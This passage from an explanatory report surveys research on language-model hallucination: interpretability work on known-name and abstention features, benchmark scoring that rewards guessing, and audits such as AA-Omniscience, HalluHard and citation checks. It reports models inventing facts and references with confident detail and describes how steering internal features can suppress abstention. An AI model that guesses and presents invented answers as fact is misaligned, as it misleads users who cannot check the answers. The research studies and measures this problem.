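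A different team had already found something similar in other models, which strengthens the evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

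They then searched for features that were active for one group of names but not the other. The best ones distinguished the groups across all four types of name. "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activate the unknown-name feature.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them, and nearly all when they turned up the unknown-name feature. When they altered the model so it couldn't use that feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still cause a fabrication. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when this feature was turned up. The effects were weaker in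 the two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, yet the features control refusals in the chat version. Pretraining had evidently produced a way to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected it to refusing. The features also affect certain components in the model's later layers, which normally use the name in the question to retrieve facts about it. Turning up the unknown-name feature makes these components use the name less, even when the name is famous.

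### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A mechanism that responds to names can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

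Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed Haiku's tendency to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues reduced their activity enough, Haiku declined to answer. The fabrication therefore seems to have depended on Haiku recognising Karpathy's name.

A model can recognize a person's name and still know very little about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares recognition with knowledge in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, using well-known, obscure and invented names. Even in the smallest version, internal activity separated the well-known names from the obscure ones almost perfectly. But that version gave no fully correct answers about 42 well-known athletes, while the larger ones gave 2, 10 and 19. More lenient marking raises the four scores to 6, 16, 24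 and 33. If the smallest model declined only when a name was unfamiliar, it would answer all 42 questions and get something wrong every time.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes models' errors on questions about scientists to learned links between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a field. The questions required models to choose between candidates. If models were simply drawn to famous names, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer in every setting tested. In one setting of Claude, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not. Haiku's answer about Karpathy fits the explanation of learned links, since both Karpathy and the paper are strongly linked to deep learning.

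A better mechanism would respond to whether the model has the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a feature in a small Gemma chat model, using only questions it had answered. The best feature they found is also active in text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, this feature tells them apart about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but much less reliable than the recognition of names.

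*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that if assistants decline whenever a name is unfamiliar, people who ask about obscure subjects will get fewer answers. It also finds that anyone able to alter a model's internal activity can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

### When the push to abstain is too weak

A model can also carry information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others required several documents, one of which was missing. The last kind resembles a common situation in which a user asks about a file the assistant never received.

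Before a model produced any text, Nguyen and colleagues compared its highest score for a first token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to give the type of response whose first token had scored higher.

The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions they could answer. But it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

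Nguyen and colleagues traced this bias towards answering to typically about 5% of a model's components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act later. Even when a model eventually declined to answer, its internal activity increasingly favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of its layers, and only then shifted towards abstaining.

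Moderately strengthening the components involved in abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also increased the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening these components a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the same components and predict whether a question was answerable. Its decisions were correct 12 percentage points more often than the models' own, and it declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The models therefore contain more information about what they can answer than their behaviour reflects. However, the study covers only recognising unanswerable questions, not answerable questions whose answers the model has never seen, such as a particular person's birthday.

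These results seem to conflict with those for Haiku, which declines by default. The differences in models and methods may be enough to explain the conflict. The questions also differ, and an unanswerable question can contain many familiar names, which in Haiku would suppress the default of declining.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) showed how hard it is to make the open model Qwen3-4B decline questions about invented things without also making it decline questions about real ones. They wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about the nonexistent "Starlight Reverie", and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. When they added this difference to the middle layers as the model answered new questions,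 it abstained more often on invented names, but it also declined more questions about real names. Subtracting the difference made the model abstain less often on invented names. Random changes had no such effect.

Whoever trains an assistant has to decide how many good answers to sacrifice to avoid a bad one. The usual tests of language models imply a particular tradeoff.

### What the scoring rewards

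Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues prove this in a 2025 preprint for any question with a finite number of possible answers, one of which is correct. At least one of those answers must have some chance of being right, so giving it earns more on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues also imagine a model that never hallucinates and admits when it is unsure. A second model that is identical, except that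 it guesses when unsure, will get a higher score.

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side t, the correctness threshold. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. An examiner could create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Under either scheme, a model can follow the rule only if its estimate of p, its chance of being right, is reasonably well calibrated.

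Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues report results for two of the company's small models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini (listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini). The last three rows below give the scores per 100 questions, calculated by applying the formula to those results.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
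|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini is not very cautious either. When it answers, it is right only 46% of the time, so with a penalty of 1 point per error it would score less than the zero it would get by abstaining on every question.

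Neither model was told of any penalty, so these scores do not measure how well either would do if it had been. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, with and without a note that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. Without the note, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. With it, abstentions fell to 1.5%, correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers rose to 76.7%. That made GPT-5-mini slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right with the same note.

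GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more of every 100 questions and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

Most tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on prominent leaderboards in 2025, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains problems such as hallucinations should score 5 or 6. An admission of ignorance may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

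These scores can affect how models behave because developers use them to choose training data, methods and which version to release. Human raters' preference for confident answers may also make models more likely to answer when they do not know.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination, they tested a simple method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

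The method is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the user the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". This should catch many invented details, because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

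| Model | Correct, no penalty stated | Wrong, no penalty stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

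When the question didn't mention a penalty, the check cut wrong answers by anywhere from a third to more than two thirds. It also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have a reason not to use it. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The result for a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because Kalai and colleagues used a different check. Abstaining can't help when errors aren't penalized, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains were 0.01 or 0.02 points per question.

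At a penalty of 1, most of the check's benefit also comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the model knows about it. If the examiner deducts a point for each error without telling GPT-5, the check raises its score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty raises the score with the check only slightly more, to 0.30. Without the check, stating the penalty has a larger effect, raising the score from 0.05 to 0.18, because GPT-5 then adjusts its own behaviour.

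The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Clear incentives in the prompt therefore do not make up for poor calibration.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that models guess because they only compute the next token, not because tests reward guessing. On this view, a model "does not choose between answering and not answering", so rewards can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from producing something.

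"I don't know" is a series of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. A short note about scoring reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%. Incentives can lead to guessing without a model choosing anything, if developers keep the versions that score well and those versions tend to guess.

A more serious objection is that the explanation has not been tested directly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply would differ between the two.

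The *Nature* case study shows that the scoring rule changes which method looks better, but not that benchmark scores caused any of the four models to guess. Stronger evidence would come from training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing how often each version fabricates answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can also resist the pressure to maximize benchmark accuracy, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini.

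Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, either because the information is unavailable or because the question is ambiguous. They also argue that a model need not be very capable to recognise its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must work out how far to trust its answer.

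The case for changing the main benchmarks is that the few existing tests for hallucination have little influence compared with the hundreds that reward accuracy alone. A developer whose model abstains more might do well on the hallucination tests and still rank lower on the leaderboards that customers look at.

The proposal to state penalties has a weakness, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell an assistant how confident it should be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge how much an error matters when nobody states a penalty. Tests could measure that judgement by applying a suitable penalty to each question without revealing it, but their designers would first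 have to agree on how harmful each error is.

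## How often current models fabricate

One widely used test, AA-Omniscience, already deducts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced it in November 2025 and keeps an updated leaderboard. On the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

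The hallucination rates on this board are 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 21% for Fable 5.2. These are not percentages of the models' answers, so they don't show how often each model's answers are invented. A model that doesn't answer correctly may have abstained.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and tried them on leading models to make sure the set was hard. The tested models have no web access and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

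One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as an abstention. Another language model grades the answers.

If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, then

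accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the scoring rule from the previous section with a penalty of 1.

"Hallucination" here means factual error, because Jackson and colleagues check answers against authoritative sources rather than training data. Outdated knowledge probably explains few of the errors, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern information first published in 2025.

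### Reading the board

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the board, 67, which is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, it gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and on the other 9 it abstains or is partly right. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, which is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%.

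These results are for Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before answering. They also include a "fallback", in which a different model answers some of the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, 9% of the questions went to Claude Opus 4.8.

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would be among the top three. Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors than Fable 5.2, but it also answers fewer questions correctly.

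OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three on any of the measures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51% at the highest effort. The model before that, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% and was four points less accurate.

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from a revised set of questions, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. The rise does not seem to come from models memorising the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, because net scores across 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on those questions than on the private ones.

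Developers' own results can be harder to interpret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI published the highest score GPT-6 Astra achieved at any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's technical document does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Why a low rate can mislead

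The table converts published percentages into results per 100 questions. The last row shows an imaginary model that answers half the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%. Fable 5.2's results come from the revised questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with those of the other Claude models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
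|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 |

*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when the benchmark launched, yet Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Fable 5 gave about as many wrong answers as Haiku, but its rate was more than twice as high because it answered far more questions correctly.

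The rate can also exaggerate a change between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate rose by nine points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 gave fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave a similar number of extra right answers, so the net score did not change.

A model that answered no questions would have a hallucination rate of zero. Very small models, which store little factual knowledge, can come close, presumably because they answer very few questions. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the board, at 1%. On the current board, the small LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%.

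Whether a user should prefer the cautious model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 gives 17 more right answers than the cautious model but 22 more wrong ones, so the cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least about 80% as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 gives 29 more right answers than the cautious model and only 10 more wrong ones, so the cautious model is better only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

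A programmer who can run a suggested command and immediately see whether it works loses little from a wrong answer, and would probably want the model that answers more. Someone who can't check the answers needs to know how often the model is wrong when it answers. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 26% of Fable 5.1's answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable 5.2's and 4% of the cautious model's. None of the board's three measures shows this rate directly.

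### Short questions, long answers and invented names

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, has three tasks that test for extrinsic hallucination. The first asks short questions, and the paper reports its "hallucination rate" as the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

For this task, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so that nobody can train a model on them in advance. One question is who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The pages range from obscure to prominent. Any abstention counts as a fault because Wikipedia is presumably in every model's training data.

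Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, which are no longer current. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model abstained on 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. GPT-4o still answered more of the questions correctly, 53% against 32%.

Applying the AA-Omniscience formula to the same results raises GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 45% to 91% and lowers Llama's from 27% to 17%. GPT-4o answered 43% of all questions incorrectly, and Llama 12%. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers are told what it is a share of.

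The second task asks for at least a paragraph on subjects such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. One model splits each answer into claims, and software finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. The model then judges whether the passages support it. On average, the passages supported 71% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers and 38% of those from the worst model, Mistral Nemo. A model could do well on this measure by writing very little, so Bang and colleagues also count how many supported claims an answer contains, up to 32.

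The remaining claims were not all hallucinations. Wikipedia may not mention a fact that a model learned from a book or a news site, or the search may have missed the right passage.

The third task uses invented names, such as the bookstore Storyhouse. Some recombine real names, like the supposed animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and a language model makes up others, like the printer brand JetPrintIMIO. The score is the share of questions on which the tested model describes the thing as if it were real.

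Models may hallucinate less about invented things than about real but obscure ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 350 short questions. The art questions covered nonexistent works and real ones by little-known artists in local galleries. The research questions covered made-up papers and real ones with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and more likely to hallucinate when it was real.

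Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves some trace in the training data, enough to lead a model to guess. That would be consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy. This explanation also means a model could do very well on invented names and still fabricate details about real people and papers.

### Claims with references attached

Testing an assistant on short questions without web access is now unusual, since many products search the web. Search makes such questions much easier. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answered 95% of SimpleQA correctly. Current models also have little trouble with long answers about well-documented subjects. On LongFact, which tests such answers, GPT-5 models hallucinated in only about 1% of cases even without browsing.

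HalluHard tests models on harder material. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, medicine and research and 200 on coding. The legal questions come from an earlier study and from bar exams, the medical ones from published guidelines, and the research ones from the abstracts of both famous and little-cited papers. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The prompt instructs the model being tested to cite a source for every factual claim.

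Fan and colleagues kept costs down by using 100 conversations each in law, medicine and research, and checking up to five claims from each reply. A program searched the web, opened the full text of the cited sources where it could, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

In one example, a model claims that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper actually says that the answers should not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

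Coding answers rarely cite sources, so a whole reply counts as a hallucination if it tries to install or import a nonexistent software package, or uses a nonexistent function or option. The table therefore gives shares of replies for coding and shares of claims for law, medicine and research.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 86% | 84% | 26% |
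| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 74% | 75% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36% | 49% | 53% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 86% | 84% | 32% |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's average rate across the four subjects from 60% to 30% and GPT-5.2's from 54% to 38%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in coding.

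Search was much better at preventing false references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference without search and 7% with it, while 84% had content the source didn't support without search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28% to 6%, but unsupported content only fell from 74% to 52%.

Fan and colleagues think part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only the abstract may fill in the rest, which would be extrinsic hallucination. Misreporting a passage it has seen is intrinsic hallucination, and HalluHard's rate includes both kinds.

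The rates are also high because the marking is strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a claim fails if its citation has one wrong detail, such as the year, or if the source supports only part of the claim. A true claim that the training data supports can therefore fail because the model cited the wrong source. Such errors matter to a lawyer who has to file the citation, but 84% does not mean that 84% of what Opus 4.5 wrote about research was false.

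The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of references but only 88% of content, and the students agreed with each other on 93% of content. Small differences between models are therefore not very informative, but errors of this size can't explain how much web search improved the research results.

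Reasoning before answering helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46% without reasoning to 29% at low effort, then rose to 34% at medium effort and fell to 26% at high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources at higher effort, which created more opportunities for error.

### Errors over a conversation

In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the input for each new reply. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (about 20%) in later replies. Most of the other models they examined repeated less than 10%.

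So few references recur that repetition alone can't explain much of an increase, though an early mistake could also affect later replies in other ways. The follow-up questions may also be harder. For law, the prompt tells the simulated user to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, which probably leads to less familiar material. Asking the same follow-up question with and without the earlier replies would help separate the two explanations.

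In coding conversations, the fabrication rate went down. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations tend to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to fabricate.

The newest models tested in HalluHard came out in December 2025, and current ones may well do better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 59% across the four subjects, compared with 72% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. AA-Omniscience scores have risen since December, which also suggests improvement, but that test uses short answers without references, so it can't show how much lower current models' rates on HalluHard would be.

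### Conversations with real users

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) measures how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 conversations taken from a collection of a million that people had with language models between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two replies. Human annotators judged that 251 of the 800 replies, or 31%, contained a hallucination.

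That figure covers much more than fabrication. In 85 of the replies, the model's answer didn't match the user's request, as when someone asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. Another 9 replies contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. The remaining 157, about 20% of all replies, conflicted with facts, but these include faulty reasoning, such as a muddled explanation of the energy of a falling object. Maths and number problems had the highest rate of any topic, at 60%. Ren and colleagues don't count invented names, dates and references separately, but these must make up less than 20% of the replies.

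Their selection may also have removed some of the conversations most likely to contain fabrications. They excluded any in which the original collectors had blanked out personal names for privacy, which probably removed many questions about particular people. They then grouped the rest by subject and chose the most typical in each group, so unusual questions were less likely to be included.

The replies were hard to judge. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and they agreed only moderately on whether a reply contained a hallucination (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A single annotator labelled the other 200.

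AuthenHallu's 31% is a share of replies, so it can't be compared directly with HalluHard's shares of claims. If each reply made five factual claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, then errors in 31% of replies would mean that about 7% of claims were wrong. Real replies vary in length, and errors tend to occur together, so this is only an illustration.

None of these tests measures what share of the claims people get from current assistants in everyday use is fabricated. AuthenHallu uses real users' questions, but its models date from 2023 and its labels apply to whole replies. AA-Omniscience covers current models, but with deliberately hard questions and no web access. HalluHard checks individual claims, but another language model plays the user. The tests also don't measure whether a reader would have noticed the errors. Even in AuthenHallu, where real people received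 the replies, Ren and colleagues labelled only the replies, not whether users believed them.

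## Why a fabricated passage reads like a true one

A person who cites a page number has usually seen the page, so precise detail is a reasonable sign of knowledge in human writing. A language model produces a page number the same way it produces any other text, so it needs no more knowledge to give an exact reference than a vague one.

Form is easier for a model to learn than content. A paper's page numbers may appear in the training text only a few times, whereas reference lists repeat the same layout. A model that has stored nothing about the paper can still put author, year, title and journal in the right order and punctuate them correctly. Legal citations, trial summaries and biographical notes have standard layouts too. These patterns supply a passage's grammar, tone and format whether its details are true or invented.

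### The parts of an invented reference

Naser describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand. The fabricated ones often combined real authors with titles that nobody had published. A reader who looks up one of these authors finds a real researcher, perhaps in the right field, and may take that as confirmation that the paper exists.

In a fabricated citation, the title is more likely to be invented, but it reuses the vocabulary of its subject. For example, GPT-4.1 wrongly credited Ian Goodfellow with a survey whose title began with "Generative Adversarial Nets".

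The journal may be real but never have published the paper. The year is always plausible, though it tends to be too recent. In Naser's audit, references that failed a database check were dated about a year later, on average, than those that passed.

A model can produce a well-formed identifier, such as a PubMed number or a DOI (a code that leads to a paper's permanent web address), without basing it on a real paper. The identifier looks like the strongest evidence because each one belongs to a single paper. The PubMed numbers in Alkaissi and McFarlane's test led to unrelated papers, so an identifier helps only if the reader looks it up and compares the paper's title with the one cited.

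### How often the references fail

Naser asked ten models from six developers for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web access, and most were the smaller versions in their families. They produced 69,557 references, which a program looked up in three scholarly databases. It scored each reference against the closest entry it found:

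score = 60T + 20A + 20Y

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words across both. A measures the overlap between the author lists, and Y measures the agreement on the year. All three range from 0 to 1. A reference passed if it scored 80 or more, and all others count as hallucinated in the main results.

By that rule, 42% of the references failed. The rate was lowest for GPT-5-mini, at 11.4%, and highest for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 56.8%.

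The rule penalizes small mistakes in a title heavily. Suppose a real title has eight different words and the model gets two of them wrong. The two versions share six of their ten distinct words, so T is 0.6, and the reference scores 76 even if the authors and year are perfect. But a reference with the correct title and year and entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes, and the journal doesn't affect the score.

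Naser had another language model search the web for a sample of 225 references. It found all 75 that had passed, 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower. Most references in the middle group were therefore to real papers, and that group accounts for 58% of all failures. The table shows how much the rates fall if the pass mark is 65.

| Model | Failed with a pass mark of 80 | Failed with a pass mark of 65 |
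|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With the lower pass mark, about 17% of all references fail. GPT-5-mini still does best, and Claude 4.5 Haiku still does worse than the version before it, so a newer model is not always a safer source of references.

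Only 6% of the original failures resembled no paper in the databases, and Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers rather than invent new ones. This conclusion is convincing for the middle group, where the web search found nearly all the papers. It is less convincing for the 31% of failures that scored between 50 and 64, because the databases are so large that an invented title made of a field's usual words will overlap with some real title by chance.

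With the original pass mark, 55.0% of references failed when prompts asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% failed when prompts asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models did worse on recent work. Naser attributes this to the training data, in which many texts mention a classic paper but few or none mention a new one. The differences between fields are consistent with this explanation. The failure rate was 27% in AI, where many papers are on the open web, and 50% in structural engineering, where most are behind subscriptions.

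Both rates, 55.0% and 74.1%, are higher than the overall 42%, probably because the total also includes a third kind of prompt, which gave the model a list of papers and told it to pick five. Copying from a list is much easier than recalling from memory, so these prompts lower every model's overall rate, while the strict pass mark raises it. The contrast between recent and classic papers is therefore more informative than any single percentage in the audit.

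The request required at least eight papers, but also required the models to cite only papers they were confident exist. A model that could recall only four had to break one of these instructions. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many references as most of the other models, which probably explains part of its low rate.

Naser also tested the models with a prompt that told them not to cite papers or authors. None of the 3,030 replies contained a reference, and Naser infers that asking for references causes the fabrication. But because the models were following an instruction, these replies don't show what they would do in a conversation where nobody mentions references.

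### Traces that software can find

Invented references differ slightly from real ones. Naser trained a classifier to separate the references that passed from those that failed. The classifier used 27 features of the text, such as title length and the number of authors, without looking anything up.

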